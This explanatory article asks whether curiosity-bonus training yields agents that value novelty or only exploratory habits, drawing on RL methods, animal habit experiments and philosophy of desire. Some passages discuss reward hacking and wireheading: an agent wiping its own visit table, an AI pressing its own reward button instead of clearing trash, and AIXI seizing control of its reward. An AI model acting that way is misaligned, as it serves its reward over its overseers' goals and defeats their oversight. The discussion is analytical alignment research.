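# Whether training with a curiosity bonus produces agents that value novelty or agents with exploratory habits

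## How a curiosity bonus trains an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A curiosity bonus is an amount the training program adds to that reward when the system reaches something new, rare or hard to predict. Researchers have used such bonuses since about 1990, mostly for tasks whose ordinary rewards are so sparse that a system acting at random would almost never find one.

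An agent trained with a curiosity bonus explores. It may have come to seek novelty for its own sake, or it may only have learned routines that used to lead to new things. The two can look the same from outside during training, and knowing what the bonus does to the agent and where it fits in the training setup helps explain why.

### Agents, policies and reward

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the learner and the environment is whatever it interacts with. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a cycle in which the agent keeps an internal state, its policy turns that state into an action, the environment returns a new observation, and the agent updates its state. The policy is the trained mapping from what the agent observes (and remembers, if it has memory) to what it does. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable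 numbers called weights.

The reward signal is the number that the training algorithm uses to adjust those weights. The policy does not normally receive this number as an input. The task reward is the part of the reward signal given for doing what the designer wants done, such as scoring points in a game. Many algorithms also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. For example, a square next to the treasure has a high value even though it gives no reward itself.

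One common way of using the reward is the policy gradient. The agent acts for a while, the algorithm adds up the reward that followed each action, and it then shifts the weights so that actions with a good sequel become more probable. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, use a standard form of the update:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. G is the return, the sum of the rewards that came after the action, with later ones discounted, and α is a small step size. Practical versions usually subtract the value estimate from G, so that an action that turns out worse than expected becomes less likely.

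The reward appears in this formula only inside G, which multiplies a change in the weights. Whether a trained policy comes to have the goal of maximising reward is disputed, although textbooks describe this as the agent's goal.

### What the bonus pays for

The update has an obvious weakness. If every attempt ends without a point, G is zero each time and the weights do not move. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of keys, doors and deadly obstacles in which rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart. An agent that presses buttons at random picks up the first key once in a few hundred thousand steps. Designers therefore add a second term:

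r = r_task + β · r_bonus

The factor β sets how much the bonus counts. The literature often calls the two parts extrinsic and intrinsic reward.

The simplest bonus uses a count of visits. In a maze, for example, the training program can count the agent's visits to each room and give the agent a bonus of 1/√N on the Nth visit. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. An agent that visits the same room a hundred times earns a total of about 18.6, while one that visits a hundred different rooms once each earns 100.

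Now suppose the agent stands between two doors. It has entered the left-hand room 99 times and the right-hand room three times, so with β at 1 the next visit earns a bonus of 0.1 on the left or 0.5 on the right. The left-hand room also gives a task reward of 1, which brings its total to 1.1, so going left earns more. With β at 3, the totals are 1.3 on the left and 1.5 on the right, so going right earns more. The right-hand room keeps its lead for that visit and the next, but from its sixth visit onwards it gives less reward than the left. A well-chosen β makes the less-visited room more rewarding for a few visits, after which the task reward outweighs the bonus.

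Counting fails when the agent sees images, because almost no screen repeats exactly. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) replaces the count with a pseudo-count. A model assigns each screen a probability ρ, trains on that screen once more, and assigns it a new probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), so a large jump in probability gives a low count. If ρ is 1/100 and ρ′ is 2/101, the pseudo-count is 1, as if the agent had seen the screen once before. The bonus is again one over the square root of the pseudo-count.

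Other designers reward the agent for prediction error. This can reward it for seeing things that are unpredictable but irrelevant, like leaves moving in the wind. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem with two networks in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. The first learns to infer the agent's action from the views before and after it. To do so, it needs to keep only the features of the scene that bear on the agent's own actions. The second predicts these features for the next moment, and the bonus is its squared error times a constant. With this bonus and no game score, an agent learned to cross more than 30 per cent of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

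Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a method that needs less computation. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor network trains on the agent's experience to reproduce the list. The predictor does badly on observations unlike those it has trained on, so its error serves as a measure of novelty. On Montezuma's Revenge, the method reached a mean score of 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. A later variant, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), replaces the fixed target with samples from a distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

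In a well-known failure, an agent rewarded for failing to predict its next observation can stay in front of a television showing static, because static never becomes predictable. Burda and colleagues saw a version of this in an agent they used for comparison. Their game setup sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent near the edge of a room could not predict which side it would end up on. The agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms, collecting reward for the prediction error.

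Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built some of the first curious agents, had learned this lesson much earlier. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he recounts that the 1990 systems rewarded the predictor's error, while the 1991 systems rewarded its improvement. Under a bonus for learning progress, watching static earns no reward in the long run, because the predictor never gets better at predicting it. Staying in a dark room earns none either, since there is nothing left to learn. However, Burda and colleagues say that measuring improvement takes a lot of computation and is hard to scale.

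The word "novelty" can refer to several different targets. A count bonus rewards the agent for entering even a dull room, as long as it has rarely been there, while a learning-progress bonus rewards it only if the room contains a regularity that the predictor can still learn. Each bonus depends on a history as well as on the present scene.

### Where the bonus sits, and how it fades

That history is stored outside the policy. In the maze, the room looks the same on the first visit and on the hundredth. The bonus differs because the table, which is part of the training program, has changed. Pathak and colleagues describe their agent as two subsystems, one that generates the reward and one that acts. In the method of Burda and colleagues, the predictor is also a separate network. To respond to novelty itself, a policy has to get the information some other way, for instance from its own memory.

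There are partial exceptions. Burda and colleagues gave their agent a separate value estimate for future bonuses, so training produced an internal quantity that tracks upcoming novelty, although the agent uses this estimate in its training updates and not to choose actions. Schmidhuber goes further and recommends letting the part of the system that chooses actions observe the predictor's current state. An agent built this way can observe something close to the source of its bonus, which most agents in this literature cannot do.

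The bonus is also designed to shrink as the agent learns, so the rewards that train the policy keep changing. A corridor that earned a large bonus early in training later earns almost none, and the weights retain traces of both periods. Burda and colleagues note that the policy has to learn to find these temporary rewards while they last, because they lead to new places nearby.

Pathak and colleagues took the agent they had trained on the first Mario level and trained it further on the third, again with curiosity as the only reward. It reached a point it could not get past, and everything before that point soon became familiar, so the bonus nearly ran out. Its average distance fell from 319 before the extra training to 97.5 after it. The researchers loosely compare this to boredom, but they describe a simpler mechanism, in which the policy slowly degenerates as it is updated with almost no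 reward.

Some bonuses do not shrink on their own, as the television example shows. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove that bonuses based on information gain, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works, fall to zero once little uncertainty is left. They want this property because a lasting bonus changes the problem the agent is solving and can pull the policy away from the best solution to the task. Designers can also reduce a bonus's effect by lowering β during training.

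The same reasoning explains why designers usually drop the bonus at deployment. They wanted exploration for the sake of the task, and by then it has served that purpose. A deployed network's weights are also often frozen, meaning they are no longer updated, so a bonus would have no effect unless the policy received it as an input. Any exploration that continues must come from what training has already put into the weights.

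### Exploration as a reward or as a behaviour

Someone or something has to decide that exploration should earn a reward in the first place. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a formal problem, now known as the optimal reward problem. An outer process has a standard of its own, which they call fitness: offspring in the case of evolution, or whatever a designer cares about. It cannot act for the agent, but it can choose the reward function from which the agent will learn. The best choice is

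r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

where h is the life history of an agent that learns with reward r in an environment from some given range, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments and chance. There are two searches here, one inside the other. The outer search looks for a good reward, and within each lifetime the agent looks for good behaviour under that reward.

The reward function that produces the fittest agents is often different from the fitness measure. In one experiment, an agent lived on a small grid with two boxes and could eat only by opening a closed box and eating at the next step. Fitness was the number of meals. In one condition, the boxes held no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 candidate reward functions gave a hungry agent a slightly higher reward when a box was half-open than when it was closed. Agents with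 this reward function practised opening boxes while there was nothing to eat, and they were ready when food appeared.

A later experiment produced a reward very close to a curiosity bonus. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues placed a simulated bird among three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. After each meal, a new worm appeared in one of the other two corridors, where the bird could not see it from a distance. The best reward they found weighted eating at 0.147 and actions the bird had not taken recently at 0.989.

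| Reward | Average number of worms in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck, because its model of the world kept predicting food where it had found food before. The bird's case differs from ordinary training with a bonus in two ways. The bonus for an action grows back the longer the bird goes without taking it, so exploring never stops being rewarded. The bird also makes a new plan at every step, using the reward formula in its calculation. Singh and colleagues remark that most applications treat exploration as a temporary need, to be eliminated as soon as possible.

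The outer process can also be an engineer. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, define the problem as choosing an agent's internal rewards to serve the designer's goals. In *Habitats* (2026), the outer process is an evolutionary search over reward functions written as short Python programs, each paired with a policy that trained on it. These programs can record what has happened within an episode, so the history is again part of the reward function.

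But an outer process can also install the behaviour directly, without giving the agent a reward to learn from. In *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems* (2020), simulated evolution selected networks by the reward they collected, but the networks never received the reward signal. They still explored and found the reward, and some had neurons that responded to the visual cue for it. Zheng and colleagues say that a reward function stores what the agent should strive for, while a policy stores how it should behave. Knowledge in a policy takes effect immediately, whereas knowledge in a reward function works only through further learning. In their experiments, however, knowledge in a reward function carried over to changed environments and new kinds of agent, where a transferred policy did not do well.

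The designer specifies a curiosity bonus, and the training algorithm uses it to adjust the network's weights. At deployment, the designer keeps the weights and discards the bonus. A deployed network with frozen weights has only its policy, whereas an animal whose reward system favours exploration keeps that system for life.

Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a rolling skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that these situations may have kept earning a bonus because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. If the agent still jumped after someone froze its weights and removed the bonus, it might value novelty and be jumping because it expects something new to happen. In that case, it should stop when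 nothing new happens and look elsewhere. Or it might have an exploratory habit, with the sight of a skull triggering the jump as it did in training.

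## What counts as valuing novelty, and what counts as a habit

An agent that keeps jumping over a rolling skull after its curiosity bonus is removed may value novelty or have an exploratory habit. It may also be looking for a key, or heading for something bright that used to lie near new places. These explanations predict different behaviour once the surroundings change, so each needs its own definition.

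### Six things training could leave behind

Instrumental exploration means exploring to get information that helps reach another goal. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, describe an agent at the centre of a T-shaped maze. A reward lies in either the left or the right arm, and a coloured cue at the bottom of the maze shows which. An agent that goes straight to an arm fails half the time, while one that visits the cue first can then choose the correct arm with high confidence. Once the agent is sure where the reward is, it no longer needs the cue, but to an observer who has not noticed the reward, the detour looks like curiosity for its own sake.

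An exploratory habit is a routine that tended to find new things in training and that an agent repeats in response to what it currently observes, whether or not the routine still finds anything new. In a simulation in *Active inference and learning*, an agent could visit a cue that showed which of two arms held a reward, or go directly to an arm. The reward stayed in the same arm for 64 trials, but the agent started with the belief that both arms were equally likely. It acquired the habit of going to the cue first and then to the arm, and after that it never took the direct route, although it had nothing left to find out.

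A novelty-sensitive rule is a fixed rule that responds to what is new, such as "take the unvisited door", without seeking novelty by other means. It is easy to mistake for a value because the agent remembers which doors it has used and changes its choices as rooms become familiar. But if the agent has used every door and has seen a lever open a new wing of the maze, it still leaves the lever alone, because the rule covers only doors.

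A correlate goal is a goal directed at something that accompanied novelty in training, such as movement or bright objects. If the agent always started from the same room, new rooms would mostly have been far from the start, and it might have learned the goal of getting far away. Such an agent would pull the lever and plan new routes if they took it farther, so it could easily be mistaken for an agent that values novelty. The difference would show if the agent walked past a new room that opened right beside the start.

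An agent values novelty if it chooses actions, familiar or not, because it expects them to lead to something new, and for no further end. Its behavior can still look repetitive. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes a reader who finishes a book and walks back to the same corner bookshop. The reader takes the same walk each time but buys a different book. If the shop stopped getting new stock, a reader who went there for novelty would try another shop, while one who went out of habit would keep going.

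Finally, an agent could pursue the bonus number itself, which is a form of reward-seeking, or acting on beliefs about what the reward process will reward. In normal training this is very hard to tell from valuing novelty, because the bonus is highest where things are new. Wiping the table of visits would show the difference, because a room the agent knows well would then earn the full bonus again. An agent that knew about this and pursued the bonus would go back to the old room, and it would wipe the table itself if it could. An agent that valued novelty would have no reason to do either. Most policies never receive the bonus as an input, and the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that training on a reward does not by itself make reward the agent's goal.

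One network can contain several of these at once. For example, it might choose a corridor because it predicts that the corridor leads somewhere new, but jump at every skull out of habit.

### How experimenters test for a goal in rats

Habits and fixed rules have no goal behind them, and psychologists have long had ways to test whether an animal's action has one. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a goal-directed action as one that an animal performs because it remembers and values the outcome. A habit is a well-practised action that cues trigger automatically, without the animal thinking of the outcome. An experimenter can therefore test for a goal by changing how much the animal wants the outcome, or by changing whether the action produces it.

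Outcome devaluation changes how much the animal wants the outcome. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams, and later researchers have kept the same basic design:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. The rat gets pellets without having to press, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. It comes to refuse the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and the same injections on separate days, so it does not connect them.
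3. Both groups go back to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

If the rats with the aversion press less than the controls, they were pressing to get the pellet. If they press just as much, the pressing is a habit, even though they would reject a pellet if they got one. The last phase has to take place without pellets. Otherwise a rat could learn to stop pressing by getting a pellet it now dislikes, and the experimenter could not tell whether it had been pressing for the pellet in the first place.

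The result of a devaluation test depends on the amount of training. Drummond and Niv (2024) give four daily sessions as an example of short training and 15 of extensive training. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* replots older data in which devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had earned 120 rewards but had little effect in rats that had earned 360. All the rats pressed less as the test went on, because they were still learning. A network with frozen weights cannot adjust this way unless it has some form of memory.

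Long training does not always produce a habit. Bouton and colleagues trained rats to press while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once they disliked the pellets. Only half of the tones in that experiment brought a pellet. When every tone brought one, a habit formed. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. A curiosity bonus shrinks in one place and appears in another, so by analogy it might favour goal-directed behaviour over habits. The analogy is weak, though, because the policy-gradient update has no obvious counterpart to a rat's attention to its own behaviour.

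Contingency degradation changes whether the action produces the outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical experiment, in which a rat learns to press a lever for pellets, and then the pellets start to arrive whether it presses or not. The rat likes the pellets as much as before, but a goal-directed rat presses less because pressing no longer makes a difference. Devaluation also has a version with two actions, in which a lever gives pellets and a chain gives sugar solution. The experimenter lets the rat eat its fill of one food and then checks whether it cuts back on the matching action more than on the other, since a rat that was merely tired or unwell would cut back on both.

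A rat that fails to adjust may have a habit, but it may also be confused, or the devaluation may have been too mild. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviewed experiments on actions triggered by cues. Weak devaluation, such as letting participants eat their fill, did not affect these actions, while strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted them. Habits have also been hard to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments from 2011 to 2016 that tried to create habits through extensive training, and all five failed.

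Devaluation tests are also harder to interpret for trained agents than for rats, because the experimenter knows what outcome the rat is working for but may not know what the agent is pursuing. Suppose a researcher makes novelty worthless to an agent, and the agent keeps exploring. It may be exploring out of habit, or it may have been pursuing something correlated with novelty, such as bright objects, that the researcher did not devalue. A test that changes only novelty cannot distinguish these two cases.

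### Whether habits store values

Researchers also disagree about what a habit consists of. On one view it is a cached value, a stored number that sums up how much reward an action has brought in the past. *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition* describes a learner of this kind, called model-free, as one that has no model of its environment and takes no account of what an action will bring now. A standard rule for updating such a number is

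Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in situation s, and R is the reward just received. Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the next situation, γ discounts later rewards, and α is again the step size. A rat with a high stored value for pressing keeps pressing after it comes to dislike the pellets, because that value has not yet changed.

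Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig defend a different view in *Habits without values* (2019). In their model, a habit grows stronger each time the animal performs the action, whatever follows. A simple rule of this kind is

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α · [c − H(s, a)]

where H is the strength of the habit, and c is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for the alternatives. The rule contains no reward. With α at 0.1, a habit that starts at zero reaches about 0.65 after ten repetitions and 0.88 after twenty, whether the action paid well or not at all.

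Reward still affects habits indirectly. The animal also has a goal-directed system that learns from reward, and the habit system strengthens whatever the animal does, including actions the goal-directed system chose. An action the animal often takes for a good reason can therefore become a habit that no longer depends on that reason. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated choice between two actions. Action A was rewarded half the time and B never was, until the probabilities swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was better. The habit system kept favouring A until long after the swap, and changed only after the agent had been choosing B more consistently.

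In support of their view, Miller and colleagues point out that habits and goal-directed actions depend on clearly separate brain circuits, while the two kinds of value learning in computational models, with and without a model of the environment, largely share the same circuits. Recent behavioural studies also support it. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) found that habits in its task grew only through repetition. In *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025), people tended to repeat sequences of actions, and this tendency did not depend directly on past rewards. However, *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (2026) simulates habit formation and devaluation with reinforcement learning alone, so the rat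 results do not settle the matter.

A network trained by policy gradient fits neither account exactly. Reward shapes every update, as in the cached-value view, but the trained policy stores tendencies to act and need not store how much reward each action brought. Other networks store a value for each action and choose the action with the highest value. But a high value for opening a door may only reflect the bonus that opening it used to earn, so it does not show that the agent values novelty.

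The two accounts also differ in what they predict if training continues without the bonus. Cached values should fall as opening the door repeatedly yields no reward, whereas a habit that grows by repetition should get stronger each time the agent opens the door. Neither the values nor the habit can change once the weights are frozen.

### Desire as a role in learning

The rat tests examine what drives an action, but the reward theory of desire, which the philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed in 2004 and developed with Nomy Arpaly in 2014, defines desire by what drives learning. As Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers reinforcement learning. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back to match his partner, and the partner smiles.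 If Juan's brain responds with a signal that makes the step more likely in future, Juan desires the smile or the approval behind it.

The reward theory competes with a simpler one, on which to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn's counterexample to the simpler theory is Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. It seems odd to say that he wants the radios on. The reward theory doesn't imply that he does, because on that theory a disposition to act is not enough for a desire. An agent with an exploratory habit resembles Radioman.

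A system still training on a count bonus seems to meet the definition of desiring novelty, because its table of visits represents which rooms are new, and reward based on that table drives the learning. But the table is not part of the policy, so on this theory the whole training system desires novelty, and the policy is only the part that gets adjusted. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* similarly distinguishes between a system that maximises reward as a whole and a part of it that acts on desires, which a separate training process keeps adjusting to match the reward. The distinction is less noticeable in an animal, because the reward system and the rest of the brain are in the same head.

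People keep their standing desires while asleep or under anaesthetic. Schroeder explains this by locating a desire in how the reward system is organised, which stays the same even when nothing is activating it. By the same reasoning, a system might keep its desire for novelty if an engineer paused its updates for an afternoon and left everything else in place. Ordinary deployment also removes the bonus, so nothing in the frozen copy would treat a new room as a reward. On the reward theory, the copy therefore does not desire novelty, even if it makes elaborate plans to reach new rooms. The exception would be a policy that can learn within its own memory while its weights stay fixed. If new things act as rewards in that learning, the copy does desire novelty.

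The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) notes that the theory allows a creature that by nature can neither move nor feel to have desires, provided it can represent things and learn in the right way, and that many people will find this outlandish. Leonard Katz's review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the theory conflates two senses of "reward". In everyday speech a reward is something a person wants, while in learning theory it is something that reinforces behaviour. This objection is especially strong for artificial agents, because if engineers had called the bonus an "update weight", nobody would have been tempted to infer a desire. Richard Holton's review of *In Praise of Desire* (2014) in the same journal suggests that some desires may come from judgements about what would be best rather than from reward.

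Pober accepts that desire belongs to the reward system but places it in a different part. The system computes both the reward received and the reward to expect, and Pober identifies desire with the expectation. For example, Marge finds the thought of frog legs disgusting, but she tries them out of politeness and loves them. The original theory seems to imply that she desired frog legs before she tasted them, because her reward system was already set up to respond to them. On Pober's version, her desire begins when she comes to expect them to be good.

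The revision might help the frozen copy qualify as valuing novelty, because a network can still estimate future bonuses after the bonus is removed. Burda and colleagues' agent, for example, learned a separate estimate of them. However, a frozen estimate may only record which screens used to earn bonuses. Unless the network also has a memory, its estimate for a room stays high after a hundred visits, which is not much like valuing novelty.

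Under the original theory, the frozen copy's desires depend on whether somebody deleted the bonus code, even though deleting it does not change what the copy does. The definition of valuing novelty given above is more useful for predicting behaviour because it depends on how the agent chooses.

### Butlin's criteria for agency and desire

The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, proposes criteria for when systems trained by reinforcement learning pursue goals. He starts from Fred Dretske's account of action. For Dretske, a bird's pecking at red pellets is an action if the bird has an internal state that correlates with red pellets and has learned to peck when in that state partly because of the correlation. Butlin objects that an image classifier meets the same conditions when it learns to label pandas, yet it does not pursue any goal. He therefore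 also requires that the system be capable of instrumental behaviour, meaning that it produces outputs because they contribute to good performance over a whole episode, for instance by giving access to later rewards.

Agents trained with a curiosity bonus normally pass this test. They learn to walk down a familiar corridor that leads to new rooms, because the updates credit the earlier steps for the later bonus. Only an agent trained solely on the immediate bonus would be unable to learn this.

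This standard is much lower than the rat tests. An agent that still walks down the corridor when the rooms beyond are no longer new fails a devaluation test, but it may still count as an agent on Butlin's account, because its training explains why it learned the walk. Butlin ties goals to a history of learning or selection, and a frozen copy has the same history as the original. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) also recognises a more demanding form of agency, in which systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may act for reasons. An agent that predicts what lies behind each door and picks the one leading to the least familiar room would be a candidate for this form of agency.

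*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides, summarises Butlin's later argument about desire in language agents, which are language models with added software for memory and action. Butlin grants that many of them are agents and represent their goals, but he takes the Radioman case to suggest that desire requires more. The system must also choose actions through practical reasoning, which can succeed or fail at serving its aims, and it must acquire its desires through a process that tends to make them fit together. Shared reward signals can help with this, as can frustration that leads an agent to revise its aims. An agent trained on the sum of a task reward and a curiosity bonus went through some of this process in training, but once its weights are frozen, its aims may have no way to change. The slides also raise the question of whether these conditions are necessary for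 desire or only typical of human desires.

Another of Butlin's papers, *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017), disagrees with Schroeder more directly. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it sharply distinguishes desires from basic drives such as hunger. If that distinction is right, a built-in curiosity bonus could be closer to hunger than to a desire.

In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks what it would take for an AI system to have experiences that feel good or bad. Consciousness is one requirement, but much of the talk covers functional requirements, which are relevant to the frozen copy. In standard training, the reward arrives after the network has processed its input, so it doesn't affect that processing. Yet Butlin sees no reason to think that ongoing training is necessary for such experiences. When AlphaGo plays Go, one of its networks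 evaluates possible future positions, and these evaluations affect its moves even though it is receiving no reward.

Butlin's contrast case is someone whom past conditioning makes turn left at a junction. Reaching the junction causes the turn, and the person doesn't evaluate what lies to the left. A frozen agent that rated imagined rooms by how new they were, and moved towards the highest-rated one, would resemble AlphaGo in evaluating where its actions lead. An agent that jumped whenever a skull appeared would resemble the person at the junction.

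### A taste for novelty and a single question

The reader in the bookshop has a lasting taste for new books and, while reading one, also wants to know what happens next in that story. Ady and colleagues call this second state specific curiosity, which the psychologist George Loewenstein described as "the desire for a particular piece of information". The distinction goes back to Daniel Berlyne, who separated exploring to learn something specific from exploring to relieve boredom or find stimulation. He doubted that the second kind had much to do with curiosity.

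Suppose a novel mentions a splash of dark fluid on a white-papered wall. The reader knows what fluids and walls are, and so can wonder how the splash got there without having any idea of the answer. Specific curiosity needs something the reader knows they don't know, and it ends when they find out. Ady and colleagues list this ending among its five main properties. Another is that learners voluntarily expose themselves to situations that make them curious, which is why the reader goes back to the bookshop for another novel. They built a simple agent with these properties and put it in a grid world where certain locations gave it a target to find. The agent went directly to each target, and over time it learned to prefer the locations that gave it targets.

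An agent that stops exploring may have found out what it wanted to know. If it wanted to know what was in one sealed room, it should lose interest after looking inside, and this would not show that it had been acting out of habit. An agent with a lasting taste for novelty would also lose interest in that room, but it would look for another. Standard curiosity bonuses reward novelty whether or not the agent had a question to answer. If such a bonus does lead an agent to value something, a lasting taste for novelty is a more natural result than specific curiosity, which also requires the agent to represent what it does not know.

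## Does a reward signal become the trained agent's goal?

The standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, list the idea that agents maximise reward as one of the field's three core assumptions, and note that researchers have begun to question it. If the assumption held for trained policies, an agent trained with a curiosity bonus would pursue the bonus and go to new places only to obtain it.

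Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a reward signal usually doesn't become the trained agent's goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward an AI for putting trash in a can. Given the chance, a reward optimizer would press the button itself and leave the trash on the floor. Turner thinks reinforcement learning probably won't produce agents whose main aim is reward, though he expects them to care about it a little.

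Both sides agree that the training algorithm searches for weights that bring in more reward. They disagree about what the resulting policy pursues, which is easy to confuse with what the algorithm searches for. Turner recounts an argument with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio after a workshop talk. A reader suggested that Bengio was talking only about the training process, but Turner was fairly sure he meant the trained policies.

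### The steps of Turner's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. When an action leads to reward, training makes the agent more likely to act that way in similar situations, and so strengthens the thinking that produced the action.
2. Early in training, this thinking is about the world (the trash, the can, the way to the can) and not about reward.
3. The goals that grow out of this thinking are therefore goals about the world.
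4. An agent that has such goals, and understands its own training, has a reason not to let reward replace them.

Turner illustrates the start of this process with someone who goes out for pizza with friends. On the way, they think that the shop is nearby and that the evening will be fun. The taste of the pizza triggers a reward in the brain, which makes these thoughts more likely to lead to the same actions next time. None of these thoughts was about reward. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought, and over time they might have come to want reward for its own sake. So Turner accepts that an agent can come to seek reward, but the most direct path starts with an agent that already acts on thoughts about reward.

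### What an update strengthens

Turner has since corrected the first step. He originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022, he added a note that this is not true of policy-gradient methods in general, and he now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

The difference matters when a network represents something without using it. Suppose it represents that the walls are blue, but the colour plays no part in its decision to pick up a piece of trash. The policy-gradient update moves the weights in whatever direction makes that action more probable, so it can also start to connect blue walls with picking up trash, which gives the colour some influence on the next choice.

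If the network had a concept of reward, that concept could gain influence in the same way. Turner accepts this, but thinks that learning tends to build on what a network already does. For example, someone who runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run away from large furry animals. This claim about what is easy to learn is plausible, but the update formula does not guarantee it.

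### Where an idea of reward could come from

The best support for the second step is that a policy normally observes trash or rooms and never receives its reward as an input. Turner also addresses why an early agent wouldn't think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then do it". He asks why an agent working in a blue room wouldn't think "if putting trash away will make the wall blue, then do it". His point is that reward is only one of many things the agent could be thinking about.

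The comparison with blue walls is a little unfair, because some rooms aren't blue, while every rewarded action comes with reward. Training would therefore strengthen anything in the network that tracked reward more consistently than anything that tracked the walls. Turner concedes something similar about agents trained on many tasks. If an agent solves mazes and writes sonnets, thinking about mazes helps only in mazes, while thinking about reward could help with both. But he argues that wanting reward is still only one of the motives that would lead to the same decisions. He also says he has not analysed language models, which learn from text before any reinforcement learning starts.

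Many systems also contain a value estimate, which is designed to predict reward. Some agents use it to choose their actions, which can make them seem to be pursuing reward.

Steven Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that a reward signal generally does not become the trained agent's goal, even if the agent plans ahead. The planners he describes have a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of how much reward different situations lead to. They cannot look up the true reward for an imagined plan, so they rely on the estimate, which assigns value to things in the agent's model. Candy, for example, gets a high value because it has led to reward in the past, and the agent then makes plans to get candy.

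The agent's model could also include the reward signal itself, which might then acquire a high value of its own. Byrnes gives several reasons why this might not happen. One is timing, because if credit goes mainly to whatever comes just before an unexpected reward, the signal itself arrives too late. Another, which he calls "finders keepers", depends on the prediction error that drives learning in these systems:

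δ = r − v

The prediction error δ is the reward that arrives, r, minus the reward the agent predicted, v. If a child has learned to expect a reward of 1 from candy, and candy brings 1, then δ is 0 and nothing changes. Later the child learns that eating candy sets off certain brain signals. These signals predict the reward as well as candy does, but no error remains to make the child want them.

A curiosity bonus may weaken this protection. Candy keeps its reward, so an agent can learn to predict it accurately, but the bonus moves to other rooms as each one becomes familiar. An agent that predicts the bonus from the colour of a door will keep making errors until it finds a better predictor, such as the newness of the room or a reading of the bonus itself. An agent that can remember rooms but never receives the bonus as an input seems more likely to settle on newness.

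Byrnes allows that agents can want reward. He distinguishes a weak drive, where an agent wants more reward if everything else is equal, from a strong drive, where reward is all it wants. He thinks almost everyone has something like the weak drive, and that a robot with a reward button might or might not want to grab it.

### Agents that plan for reward

Both sides agree that AIXI would maximise reward. AIXI is an idealised agent that calculates which actions will bring it the most reward, and no real computer could run it. Turner agrees that it would seize control of its reward in almost all cases, but he does not think real systems trained by reinforcement learning become more like AIXI as they improve.

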